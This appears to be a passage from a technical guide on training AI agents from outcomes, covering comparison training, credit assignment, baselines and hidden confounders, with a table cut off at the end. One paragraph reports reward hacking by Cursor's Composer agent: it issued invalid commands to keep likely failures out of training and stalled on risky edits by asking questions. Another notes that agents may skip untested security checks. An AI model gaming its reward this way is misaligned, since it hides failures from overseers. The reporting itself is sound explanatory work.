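Sometimes a developer has comparisons instead of outcomes, where a judge who knows what happened picks which of two descriptions is closer to the truth. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that training on truthful comparisons can make a model's accurate probabilities much less accurate.

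The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons, gives each option a score and assumes that its chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the two options' combined score. If the scores are 3 and 1, the first option should win 75% of the time. Shi and colleagues used a model's stated probabilities as these scores. This use of probabilities goes wrong because an outcome can win a comparison by resembling what happened, even if it never happens.

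For example, suppose maintainers merge 80% of an agent's changes as written and reject the other 20%, and never repair a change before merging it. When a change is merged as written, "merged after repairs" is closer to the truth than "rejected". When a change is rejected, "merged after repairs" is closer than "merged as written". So "merged after repairs" wins half of its comparisons. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores turn into these probabilities:

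| | True frequency | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Merged as written | 80% | 66% |
| Merged after repairs | 0% | 25% |
| Rejected | 20% | 9% |

More comparisons would only bring the model closer to these wrong figures.

Shi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. Friction, delay and position varied in ways the model could not see. The researchers ran all 80 combinations for each push, so they knew the true frequencies of the 12 possible outcomes. At first, a small language model forecast a hazard accurately, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Bradley–Terry training then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. After training on the actual outcomes, the model gave only 0.4 points to outcomes that never occurred.

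The comparisons still contained the information needed to learn the true frequencies. A method given the judge's rule learned from the same comparisons and assigned less than one point to the impossible or unseen outcomes. However, developers rarely know exactly how a judge decides.

The distorted forecasts made the robot too cautious. With a safety threshold chosen before the training, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the harm but required the true outcomes that the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, the forecasts still assigned about 29 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred, but this harmed the robot's decisions only slightly. The study covers one simulated task and one small model, although the mathematical argument does not depend on either.

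### Training on users' choices

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on outcomes from users. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a version of the model that C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025.

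In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, showing it earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. It never states a probability, and the reward only requires it to judge which side of 25% the chance falls on. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of later edits elsewhere in the code.

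Cursor repeatedly released an updated model, collected users' responses and trained on them, with each round taking about two hours. The final model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues note that sometimes no person or model, however capable, could predict the next edit from the code, and that the model should then show nothing.

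Acceptance is a quick but incomplete measure of success. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, and programmers never judge the suggestions that the model withholds. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, aiming for a high acceptance rate in its Copilot assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code stays in the file.

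Cursor later used the same approach to train Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, and found further flaws in the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. It evidently had some ability to predict its own failures, but the reward taught it to keep them out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward again.

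## Crediting a late or noisy result to the right decision

Suppose a coding agent spends twenty steps on a bug. At step 3, it concludes that the fault is in the code that reads dates, when it is actually in a database query. It then edits the date code carefully and checks its formatting. At step 20, it submits the change, and the tests fail. The log contains one failure and twenty steps that might have caused it, so the operator faces a credit assignment problem, which is to work out which steps were responsible.

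The simplest method, which GRPO from the last section usually follows, gives every step the same credit. Over enough attempts this exposes the mistake, because wrong diagnoses turn up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, while harmless steps turn up about equally in both. But this takes many attempts, and longer tasks need more. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a review of 69 related papers, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. Runs in one setup for software tasks averaged about 64 turns, so a wrong command on turn 3 would receive the same penalty as dozens of correct turns after it.

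### Discounting and learned value estimates

Discounting gives more credit to steps closer to the result. The learner multiplies the result by a discount factor, such as 0.9, once for every step between the action and the end. Step 20 then gets full credit or blame, step 19 gets 90% and step 3 gets 17% (0.9¹⁷). This suits tasks where actions produce results quickly. In this example, the wrong diagnosis at step 3 gets only about a sixth as much blame as submitting the change at step 20. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that time is only a rough guide to which actions mattered.

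A learned value estimate gives more precise credit. A second model, called a critic, estimates the chance of success after every step, and each step's credit is the change in that estimate.

| Step | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 60% | |
| 1. Reads the bug report | 60% | 0 |
| 2. Reproduces the bug | 65% | +0.05 |
| 3. Blames the date code | 25% | −0.40 |
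| 4–19. Edits the date code | 20% | −0.05 |
| 20. Submits, and the tests fail | 0% | −0.20 |

The credits add up to −0.60, the difference between the first estimate and the result. Step 3 gets most of the blame, but only if the critic has already learned from other runs that this kind of diagnosis usually fails.

The critic can learn by comparing each estimate with the final result, which is accurate on average but noisy. A common shortcut, temporal-difference learning, trains each estimate to match the next one, so information about a failure moves backwards through the steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that with this method, the number of updates needed to correct an early estimate can grow exponentially with the delay.

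An agent's running forecast of its own success is also a value estimate, so an operator could use it to assign credit. But in Barkan and colleagues' software tasks, the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, even on repairs that would fail. Credit based on those forecasts would reward the earlier steps of a failing run and put all the blame on the last step.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

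RUDDER replaces the late reward with a series of immediate ones. A neural network with a memory reads the run step by step and predicts the final score at each point. The agent then receives the change in prediction as its reward for that step. In the ideal case,

reward for step *t* = Q(step *t*) − Q(step *t* − 1),

where Q is the expected final score given the situation and the action at that step. A last correction makes up for prediction errors, so the rewards still add up to the original score and the best strategy stays the same. If the predictions are perfect, no action changes the rewards expected at later steps. The learner can therefore judge an action by averaging the rewards that come immediately after it.

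Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid where an agent makes twenty moves but only the first two affect the score. The right pair loses 50 points at the second move and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately. The agent learned the right pair faster with RUDDER than with any other method they tested, and RUDDER's advantage grew exponentially with the delay.

RUDDER had a higher final score than the ordinary method it was built on in 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one in the other 23. It did considerably better in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Training the predictor takes extra time, the predictor has trouble with very long sequences, and its errors can create rewards for steps that achieved nothing.

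### Judging actions in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the result and estimate how likely it is that the agent had taken a given action. When an agent receives a single result at the end, their formula for the credit is

credit = (1 − π/h) × result.

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the action in that situation, and *h* is the probability that it took the action, given the result that followed. If *h* is higher than π, the action is more common in runs that end this way than in runs generally, so it probably helped cause the result.

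Suppose that in half of its runs, an agent reproduces the bug before editing. It passes 40% of all runs, and it reproduced the bug in 75% of those it passed.

| | Reproduces the bug | Skips this step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action (π) | 50% | 50% |
| Probability given a pass (*h*) | 75% | 25% |
| Credit in a run that passes | +0.33 | −1 |
| Credit in a run that fails | 0 | 0 |
| Share of runs that pass | 60% | 20% |
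| Average credit | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The average credits are correct, since the success rates of 60% and 20% are 20 points above and below the overall 40%. A run that passes without the step gets negative credit, because the agent succeeded despite skipping it. A choice that makes no difference, such as a variable's name, is equally common in passing runs and in all runs, so its credit is zero every time. Equal credit would reward or punish that choice at random, and the errors would average out only over many runs.

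The agent has to learn *h* from its own record, and if it estimates *h* poorly, it assigns credit poorly. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that these hindsight methods performed poorly on a task with little outside noise, even though an ordinary critic solved it perfectly.

Their own method is meant to estimate how lucky the agent was. They give the example of Alice, who joins a game of soccer in a city she has just moved to. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Alice doesn't know beforehand how good Megan is, so she expects an even chance of winning and would take the win as a sign that she played well. Once she has seen Megan play, she can work out that the team would probably have won anyway, so the win is weak evidence of how well she played.

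This reasoning is valid because Alice's play didn't make Megan good. Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract information from the whole run that helps predict the result but doesn't reveal which action the agent took. If the information does reveal the action, the prediction already includes the action's effect, and the credit shrinks towards zero. The agent then learns nothing, as if every result were luck. The researchers call this a form of "learned helplessness".

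One test of the method used a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door earns 1 point, and each apple earns either 1 or 10 points, with the value chosen at random for each game. An agent that collects every apple scores 10 or 100 from them by luck, which hides the one point that the key earns. An ordinary critic needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the new method learned to open it much faster. In a simpler task with almost no noise, however, the new method did worse than the ordinary one, because some information about the action leaked through and the method counted part of the agent's skill as luck.

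*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with 100 steps. The agent first chooses between a branch where its last action earns 1 or 0 and a branch that rewards it by coin flip near the start. Agents trained with methods that could not carry credit back over 100 steps settled for the coin flip. The paper's method compares what happened with what would have happened under the same random noise, so the noise cancels. It outperformed all the others when the noise was large, but not when it was small.

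### Disturbances outside the agent's control

Suppose an agent chooses between two ways of running a job, and a busy server lowers the score of both by the same amount. If the server's load doesn't affect the choice, both methods get the same mix of busy and quiet days in the long run, so the load lowers both averages equally and the difference between them is still right. In a short record, though, one method may get more of the quiet days by chance and look better than it is compared with the other.

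The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. For the difference between two averages of *n* independent trials each, it is √(2σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the results. A true difference *d* is twice its standard error when

n = 8σ²/d².

With a variance of 1 and a true difference of 0.1 between the methods, an operator needs 800 trials of each to have about a 50% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. If the server's load explains 90% of the variance and the operator measures and subtracts its effect, the remaining variance is 0.1, and 80 trials of each method give the same chance. An operator who wants to be surer needs more trials in both cases.

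How much monitoring a disturbance reduces the number of trials needed depends on how much of the variance in outcomes the disturbance explains. In the earlier example of a hidden server fault, the fault accounted for 0.031 of a total variance of 0.20. Detecting a ten-point difference in success rates between two methods would take about 160 trials of each method without a monitor for the fault and 135 with one.

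Subtracting a disturbance of this kind should narrow the margin of error and change the estimated difference no more than chance would. If the estimate changes a lot, the disturbance may also have influenced which method the agent chose. If it did, the raw averages are misleading, and more trials won't correct them.

### What a baseline may use

Reinforcement learning subtracts disturbances through a baseline, which is the result the learner expected. The learner credits the action with the difference between the actual result and the baseline. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. If π(a) is the probability of action *a*, ∇ is the change from adjusting the agent's weights, and *b* is the baseline, then its average contribution is

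Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total. If *b* differed between actions, we could not factor it out of the sum, and the proof would fail.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the baseline can use events that happen after the action. In the paper's main example, an agent sends each incoming job to one of two servers, and the best rule is to pick the shorter queue. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, the queues grow and the decision looks bad. To account for this, the baseline estimates the expected result given the jobs that actually arrived. The agent couldn't know about those jobs when it acted, but the training program can use them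 afterwards because the agent's decision doesn't affect which jobs arrive.

The method cut the variance of the updates 50-fold compared with an ordinary baseline and raised the reward in tests by 33%. Only the agent trained this way came close to the shortest-queue rule. On fuller versions of this task and on video streaming, the method scored 25–33% higher than ordinary training and beat the best handwritten rules. On simulated robots facing wind, floating tiles or a moving target, its scores ranged from 25% higher to three times as high.

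To learn the baseline, Mao and colleagues repeated the same input sequences several times in training. Training a network to learn the baseline from the raw sequence brought no significant improvement. An operator of a coding agent can use a simpler version by subtracting the average result of unrelated tasks that ran on the same server in the same hour. Adjusting for the number of crashes during the agent's own run would be a bad choice, because the agent may have caused them and the adjustment would hide its mistakes.

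Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a part that outside conditions determine and a part that the agent can affect. They studied a mobile phone network in which the agent sets the signal level at which a user may switch to another frequency band. The reward is based on how many users have slow connections, which depends heavily on how many people are using the network. If the two parts add up to the total reward, the best strategy for the agent's part is also the best for the total.

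The researchers built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Agents trained on the researchers' estimate of the controllable part of the reward reached their final performance in 165 steps. Agents trained on the full reward had achieved 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to achieve the rest.

Removing the outside part does not always help. It lowers the variance only if

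variance of the outside part > −2 × covariance of the two parts.

The condition fails if the agent tends to do well when outside conditions are bad, because the controllable and outside parts of the reward then partly cancel. Dietterich and colleagues built a case where the left side of the condition was 0.235 and the right side was 0.388. As they predicted, an agent that received only the true controllable part learned more slowly than one that received the full reward. A baseline that correctly estimates the whole result from outside conditions avoids this problem because it accounts for the cancellation.

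### Step-level credit for language-model agents

Recent methods for training language-model agents often combine credit for the whole attempt with credit for individual steps. One, GiGPO, finds points where several attempts at the same task reached an identical situation and compares the results that followed each action. Adding these comparisons to GRPO's outcome-only credit improved performance, but when a comparison is based on only a few attempts, luck in later steps also affects it.

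*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In an online shop, an agent correctly clicked on the requested flavour of meat snack in two attempts. It finished the purchase in 8 steps in one attempt, but in the other it went back through the search results and took 23. In a simulated home, an agent had to cool a pot and put it on the stove. In four attempts it washed the pot, which does not cool it, but one of those attempts succeeded because of later actions.

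| Action | Credit from GiGPO | Credit from AdaStep |
|---|---|---|
| Correct click, purchase in 8 steps | 3.33 | 1.07 |
| Same click, purchase in 23 steps | −1.51 | 0.35 |
| Washing the pot, attempt succeeded | 4.13 | 0.86 |
| Washing the pot, attempt failed | −0.74 | −0.56 |

GiGPO penalized a correct click because discounting gave the longer attempt a lower score. AdaStep multiplies the step-level part of the credit by the share of the variance in results that the choice of action explains. In the earlier example, reproducing the bug raised the success rate from 20% to 60%. The choice explains 0.04 of a total variance of 0.24, so the weight would be about 0.17. A single pass or failure is weak evidence about an action, even when the action triples the chance of success.

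AdaStep did better than every other trained method in tests with three language models on household, shopping and science tasks. It beat GiGPO by up to 9.36 percentage points and added about 1% to the time spent computing credit. It reduces misplaced credit but does not eliminate it, since it still rewarded washing the pot in the successful attempt.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses how improbable the model's own response was at each step to set the mix of whole-attempt and step-level credit. It reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compared on the household and shopping tasks, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

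Identical situations are common in small simulated worlds but probably rare in software work, where two attempts seldom produce exactly the same files. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) predicts success from the run so far, much as a critic does, so it doesn't need identical situations. It gives the prediction less weight where it is unreliable.

A more direct test is to save the state before a step and run the agent to the end several times with each of the two actions. Zhang shows that the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other, provided both sets of runs start from the same state and continue under the same rules. In the twenty-step example, the correct diagnosis might lead to success 60% of the time and the wrong one 25%. With about 14 runs of each, that difference would be about twice its standard error. Testing all twenty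 steps this way would take about 560 runs, so an operator would test only the steps that look suspicious. The operator also has to restore the files, the database and anything else that affects the result, because giving the model the same text does not recreate them.

### Right results from faulty steps

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) notes that a correct result can come from work that was sound throughout or from work that included a mistake the agent later repaired. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses 20% of bugs, and passes the tests 25% of the time after a wrong diagnosis and 80% of the time after a right one. Out of 100 runs, 5 pass after a wrong diagnosis and 16 fail after a right one. If every step in a run gets the same credit, training rewards the wrong diagnosis in those 5 runs and penalises the right diagnosis in those 16. Training will still come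 to favour right diagnoses, because runs with a right diagnosis pass more often.

Outcome feedback can correct a mistake only if the mistake lowers the success rate. If an agent skips a security check that the tests don't cover, it passes the tests just as often as before. The average credit for skipping the check is zero, so more results won't make the agent skip it less often.

The alternative is process feedback, which is given on each step instead of only on the result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having it imitate solutions written by people. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected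 one by majority vote or with a second model as judge. People then checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems for each method.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
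| Written solutions | Judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Judge trained on checked steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but rewarding final answers led to more faulty steps in solutions that ended in the right answer. In one case, the model correctly worked out that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The step error rates are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. In the first row, the rate is 7.9% if both checkers had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

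The judge trained only on final answers also reduced faulty steps, from 12.4% to 5.5%, when its scores replaced the final answers as the reward. Like a critic, it predicted after every step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final results it was trained on only 77% of the time. Outcome feedback can therefore teach a model to recognise bad steps, at least where bad steps usually spoil the result. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is unusual in this. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when a shopping chatbot earns high ratings by making false claims.

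*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model trained on results may still write reasoning that nobody can check or that had little effect on its answer. In one of the paper's tests, a second model tries to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning.

Rewarding individual reasoning steps can also cause errors. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared step rewards with result rewards on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model made derivation and arithmetic errors when rewarded only for results, and when rewarded only for steps it wrote reasoning that looked plausible line by line but often contradicted itself. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good-looking steps can teach a model to write fluent solutions that reach the wrong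 answer. Its method uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions against each other, so the scores don't raise the reward for wrong solutions as a group.

Process feedback also needs someone who can tell a good step from a bad one. A program can score a finished chip design by its size and power use, but only an expert can judge each decision that led to it. As in an audit of test results, the expert should review a random sample of runs that passed. In the misdiagnosed-bugs example, an expert who read 100 passing runs would find about seven wrong diagnoses that the results didn't show.

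## Causes the system cannot see

Some causes of an agent's results are hidden from it. Whether more results can make up for this depends on whether the hidden causes also influence which action is taken.

The server fault in an earlier example affected tasks at random, regardless of what the agent was doing. It made forecasts less precise, but it did not bias the success rate for any type of task or the comparison between two methods.

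A confounder is a hidden cause that affects both the action and the result. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the example of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to their wealthier patients. Those patients are better nourished and would have recovered without it, so the doctors' records make the drug look more effective than it is. Collecting more records from the same doctors would not correct the error.

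### A dispatcher who can tell which tasks are hard

Suppose an agent has a careful mode and a fast mode. Half of its tasks are hard, but the agent can't tell which, and the log doesn't say. An experienced dispatcher can tell, and sends 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones to careful mode. Out of 1,000 tasks, these succeed:

| | Careful mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
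| Easy tasks | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| What the log shows | 295 of 500 (59%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| If tasks were assigned at random | 72.5% | 60% |

Careful mode is better for both kinds of task, but it looks worse in the log because it gets most of the hard tasks. Currently, 68.5% of tasks succeed. An operator who trusted the log and moved everything to fast mode would expect a 78% success rate and get 60%. Moving everything to careful mode would raise the rate to 72.5%.

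As a self-prediction, however, 59% is correct. An agent that states 59% in careful mode and 78% in fast mode is perfectly calibrated as long as the dispatcher assigns tasks the same way. If the operator starts assigning tasks at random, the careful-mode forecast becomes 13.5 points too low and the fast-mode forecast 18 points too high. Errors in opposite directions just after a routing change are a good reason to suspect a confounder. Recalibrating on recent results would then correct both forecasts, but the operator needed the right figures before deciding to change the routing.

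A longer log doesn't correct this error. Increasing the number of tasks in careful mode from 500 to 50,000 reduces the margin of error around 59% from about four points to less than half a point. The operator therefore becomes more certain of a figure that is 13.5 points away from what careful mode would achieve on all tasks.

The usual accuracy scores don't reveal the problem either. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes this point about world models, which predict what will happen next to help an agent plan. A planner needs to know what would happen if the agent acted differently, but the model learned only what followed the actions in the log. It can therefore attribute outcomes to the wrong variable and still have a low prediction error on the log.

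The dispatcher's problem also arises when a company runs several language models and uses a program called a router to choose which one answers each query. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that if the router sends harder queries to the larger model, a simple comparison of logged results may make the larger model look worse.

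### Two worlds with the same log

No analysis of the log can recover the 72.5%, because a log just like it could come from a world in which all tasks are equally difficult. In that world, careful mode succeeds on 59% of tasks and fast mode on 78%, and the dispatcher assigns each task by tossing a coin. The log again shows half of the tasks in each mode and the same success rates.

Moving every task to careful mode raises the success rate to 72.5% in the first world and lowers it to 59% in the second. Even with a million log entries, any analysis that uses only the log must give the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

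Statisticians say the effect of careful mode is not identifiable from this log because the data do not determine a single value for it. The operator needs an assumption or a different kind of data to choose between the two worlds.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts such questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. In the dispatcher example, seeing covers how often tasks succeed when they turn up in careful mode (59%). Doing covers how often tasks would succeed if the operator put them all in careful mode (72.5%). Imagining covers what a different treatment would have done for tasks that have already had one. Of the tasks that the dispatcher sent to careful mode, 80% are hard, so fast mode would have succeeded on 42% of them (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%). Only the first of these three rates can be read directly from the log.

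### Using the choice an agent was about to make

Experiments answer the second question, and most learning programs experiment by trying each option themselves. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed that a program that does this can still miss the best strategy. They imagined a casino with two slot machines that detect whether a player is drunk and adjust the odds. The casino knows which machine players tend to choose, depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

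| Player | Lights | Machine the player tends to choose | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Players who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so an inspector tests them by assigning players at random. Each machine then pays out exactly 30% of the time, and the casino passes the inspection even though it pays its ordinary customers half as often.

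A standard learning program does no better than the inspector. It estimates each machine's average payout from its own trials, finds 30% for both, and has no reason to prefer either. Yet a player who always chose the machine they were not inclined to play would win 45% of the time. The experimental averages don't show this because they combine cases where machine 1 is better with cases where machine 2 is, and the observed averages don't because they include no players who went against their inclination.

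The player's inclination helps because the hidden causes produce it. A player drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and machine 2 is better in both cases, so the player doesn't need to know about the lights or the drink. The program therefore has to record the intended choice before acting, and learn a separate payout for each combination of intended and actual choice.

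In simulations of 1,000 plays, Bareinboim and colleagues measured regret, the expected wins lost by not always choosing the better machine. Regret averaged 150 wins for Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option in proportion to how likely it is to be the best. It fell to 11 when the program also used the player's inclination, and to about 1 when the program began with the casino's records of ordinary players. Those records are confounded, but they were useful because they show what happens when people follow their inclination.

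In a second version of the game, ordinary players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but players assigned at random win 35% and 37.5%, so the two kinds of evidence favor different machines. The best strategy is again to go against the player's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

An operator can do the same with the dispatcher by writing down which mode the dispatcher would choose and then assigning the mode at random:

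| Dispatcher's choice | Success in careful mode | Success in fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 59% | 42% |
| Fast | 86% | 78% |

The old log already contained the 59% and 78% figures, and the experiment provides the other two. Careful mode adds 17 points for tasks that the dispatcher would send there and 8 points for the rest. If careful mode cost nothing extra, the operator should use it for every task. If only a gain of more than 10 points justified its extra cost, the operator should follow the dispatcher.

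An intended choice helps only if it reflects information that the log lacks. If a program applies a fixed rule to the logged columns to pick the mode, its intended choice adds no information to them.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model trained on other people's decisions can go wrong when it starts to make decisions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is true of those records. When the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, so it predicts a prize with certainty, but it will be right only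 half the time.

An agent trained on the dispatcher's log could make the same mistake. In that log, 80% of the tasks in fast mode are easy. The agent may later choose fast mode without knowing how hard the task is. If it then treats that choice as evidence that the task is easy, it will state a 78% chance of success when the true chance is 60%.

A longer example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates the expert starts by playing machine 3 and loses. The loss should lower its belief that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the belief rises to 33%.

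Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it learned only from the results of its choices, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

They distinguish this from the bias in observational data, since the expert's record is a sound basis for predicting the expert. The error arises when the model's own actions replace the expert's. To train a model to avoid it, they have the expert watch the model act and say at each step what the expert would have done. Recordings of the expert are not enough, even if they contain every possible sequence of actions, because they leave out what the expert knew. The error is small when the model's observations reveal nearly everything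 the expert knew, so an agent with a detailed bug report may be at little risk. It is larger when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

### Judging a new policy from an old log

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy, or rule for choosing actions, to estimate how a new one would perform before it is used. A common method gives more weight to past runs in which the old policy acted as the new one would. For example, the dispatcher sends half of all tasks to careful mode. To evaluate a policy of always using careful mode, the method counts each careful run twice and ignores the fast runs. The result is 59%, the same as in the raw log. The method is reliable only if no unrecorded factor affected both the choices and the results.

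In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues argue that this condition almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how past decisions were made. One of their examples is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also affect whether the patient survives. If the records omit the heart failure, estimates of the effect of early antibiotics based on those records will be wrong.

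The bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In a case modelled on a published example, half of all tasks will succeed whichever mode is used. A dispatcher with a slight sense of which tasks will succeed chooses careful or fast mode at each of ten steps, picking careful mode 55% of the time for those tasks and 45% of the time for the others. Among runs that used careful mode at all ten steps, 88% succeed, compared with 12% of those that used fast mode throughout. With only one step, the figures would be 55% and 45%. An operator of an agent that takes dozens of steps should therefore be wary of even a small hidden influence on each one.

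Without any assumption about the dispatcher, the data give only a range for each mode's success rate on all tasks. For careful mode, the range is 29.5% to 79.5%, depending on how the tasks sent to fast mode would have done in careful mode. For fast mode, it is 39% to 89%. These ranges are too wide to show which mode is better.

Namkoong and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden cause can influence a decision. This limit, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the odds of a choice can differ between two cases that look the same in the log. The dispatcher's odds of choosing careful mode are 4 to 1 for hard tasks and 1 to 4 for easy ones, so Γ is 16.

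| Assumed limit (Γ) | Careful mode on all tasks | Fast mode on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 59% | 78% |
| 2 | 50–67% | 71–83% |
| 4 | 43–72% | 62–86% |
| 16 | 34–77% | 48–88% |
| No limit | 29.5–79.5% | 39–89% |

Fast mode looks better until Γ reaches about 2.5, where the two ranges meet. At that point, the modes could be equally good, with the dispatcher accounting for the whole difference. This would happen if the dispatcher foresaw every failure and sent 65% of the tasks that were going to fail to careful mode, but only 43% of the others. The true dispatcher's influence is far stronger than that, so the log is not a good reason to prefer fast mode.

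The operator can't learn Γ from the log, so they have to ask the people who made the decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range stays narrow at a plausible limit, and otherwise collecting data that resolve the confounding.

With many confounded steps, the ranges quickly become useless, so Namkoong and colleagues focus on cases where a hidden cause affects only one decision. In their simulation of sepsis care, the hidden cause affects only the first decision about antibiotics, and the true Γ is 5. Their method could show that early antibiotics were better for any assumed limit on Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method could show this only up to 1.75, too low to settle the question, since the true value was higher. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the narrowest ranges that the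 data can support for processes with no fixed end.

More powerful learning programs do not remove the problem. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) states that standard methods may miss the best policy when the data lack key factors, even with advanced deep learning models. The paper's method uses the confounded data to guide later learning through live trials, much as the casino program began with records of ordinary players.

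### Comparing the remedies

The operator has five main ways to deal with the dispatcher's hidden knowledge. The table applies each of them to the example.

| Remedy | Cost | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record how hard each task is | A label for every task | The label is accurate, and nothing else is hidden | 72.5% for careful, 60% for fast |
| Assign some tasks at random | About 225 tasks, with five extra failures | Future tasks resemble those in the trial | 72.5% for careful, 60% for fast |
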